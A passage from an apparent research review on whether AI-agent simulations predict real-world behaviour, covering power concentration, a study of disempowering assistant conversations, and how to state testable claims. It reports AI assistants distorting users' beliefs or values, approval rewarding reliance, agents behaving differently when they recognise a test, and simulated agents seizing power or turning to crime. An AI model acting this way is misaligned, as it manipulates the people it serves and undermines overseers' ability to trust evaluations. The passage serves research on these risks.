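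The top four agents' share of the score fell from 97.2% to 49.4% within a week. During that week, the platform changed its taxes, its rewards and how agents chose their actions, in two updates two days apart. The paper rightly does not attribute the fall to any one of these changes. Researchers could use a simulation to test each change separately, and the platform could then introduce the most promising one without the others.

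The prediction is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody registered it in advance and participants revised the thresholds for the study's predictions during public discussion. The first author created the platform and made a few test contributions, which the paper excludes from the concentration figures.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Most people who use AI talk to an assistant and never take part in a simulation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

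One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince the person that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

It is rarely clear from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mainly had models rate the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counts as severe. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

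| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

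The rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level for all but the severe ones. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed some relevant conversations and people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

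Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This is consistent with Oberman's model, in which approval can reward an adviser for making people rely on it. The study didn't test that mechanism, because it examined conversations one at a time and could not follow a person's reliance over time. Researchers could do that by tracking volunteers for several months.

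The study also lacks a baseline. Some of these users might have formed the same beliefs after talking to a friend or searching the web. The study is therefore good evidence that potentially disempowering conversations occur, but weak evidence of how much influence people have lost. It also doesn't measure whether power is moving to a few people or agents.

### The case for and against transfer

Wu and colleagues describe a field divided between optimists, who see simulations as a cheap way to explore social questions, and sceptics, who argue that opaque language models worsen the old problem of validating simulations. They take a position in between. When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues would still accept a broad group pattern that matches the real one, but they would be wary of exact proportions and of any single agent's path. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 limited their claims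 to broad patterns. This debate is about simulating people, and several of the objections change when the question is how AI agents will behave in real use.

Language models are trained on many stories about kings, coups and markets, and on reports of famous experiments. They may recognise a scenario even after researchers have removed the names, so an agent that seizes power in a simulated kingdom may be following a familiar plot. Agents in real use are trained on the same stories, so the simulation could still be informative if real use prompts the same plot. But the story had a large effect on behaviour in the investigation games described earlier, so a simulated kingdom is a poor guide to how agents would behave in a purchasing department.

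Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. They might then behave better than they would at work, or treat the test as a game and behave worse. We don't know the direction of the error, so we can't discount the results by a fixed amount. Emergence World's makers argue that ordinary tests resemble exams and that long runs are closer to real use, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026). Their towns also receive live news and weather, which may make a test harder to recognise, but implausible events are still a fairly strong hint. In one town, for example, a resident can burn down the library twice. A more direct check would be to put the same decision into a realistic work task and see whether the agent chooses differently.

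The low stakes of a simulation seem to matter less for the agents than for their owners. A language model doesn't get to keep the money, whether it is real or simulated. But when the money is real, as in Project Deal, owners have a reason to give better instructions, complain or cheat. Adding owners to a simulation would probably improve it more than telling the agents that their credits are valuable.

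Uniform agents are a flaw in a simulation of human society, but they can be realistic in a simulation of a company that runs many copies of one model. On Moltbook, each agent had its own personality file, so a simulation of an open platform should reproduce that variety.

Many of the models in these studies are older or cheaper than the leading ones in December 2026, and behaviour can change between versions. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners that betrayed them up to 30% of the time, while the newer Llama 3 was much more exploitative. Results from older or cheaper models can still be relevant, because cheap models also do real work and some mechanisms depend mainly on the rules. For example, a veto blocks a motion whichever model holds it. For results that depend on what a model chooses to do, researchers should test at least two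 generations and report whether the effect is growing or shrinking.

### Stating a result that others can test

A claim about real use should include enough detail for someone else to find it wrong:

- **The claim.** State whether it concerns a number, a direction or a mechanism.
- **The target.** Name the kind of system, who owns the agents and how often people step in.
- **The measure.** Define what counts, over what period, and whether it includes silent agents and groups accounts by owner.
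- **The agents.** List the model versions, persona prompts and scaffold, and which of them the researchers varied.
- **The evidence.** Report the number of separate societies and the uncertainty across them.
- **The limits.** Name the conditions that would probably stop the effect, such as a capacity limit or a tax.
- **The prediction.** Publish the threshold and the date of measurement before looking at the real system.

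For example, a researcher who has studied lending in a simulated town might write: "Allowing loans at interest raised the final Gini coefficient of credits in 11 of 12 pairs of runs (p = 0.006), with two generations of models and neutral personas. We expect lending to also increase concentration in markets where agents keep their earnings and owners rarely step in, but we don't predict by how much. If an operator introduces lending in a random half of such markets and concentration after six months is no higher in that half than in the other, our prediction was wrong."
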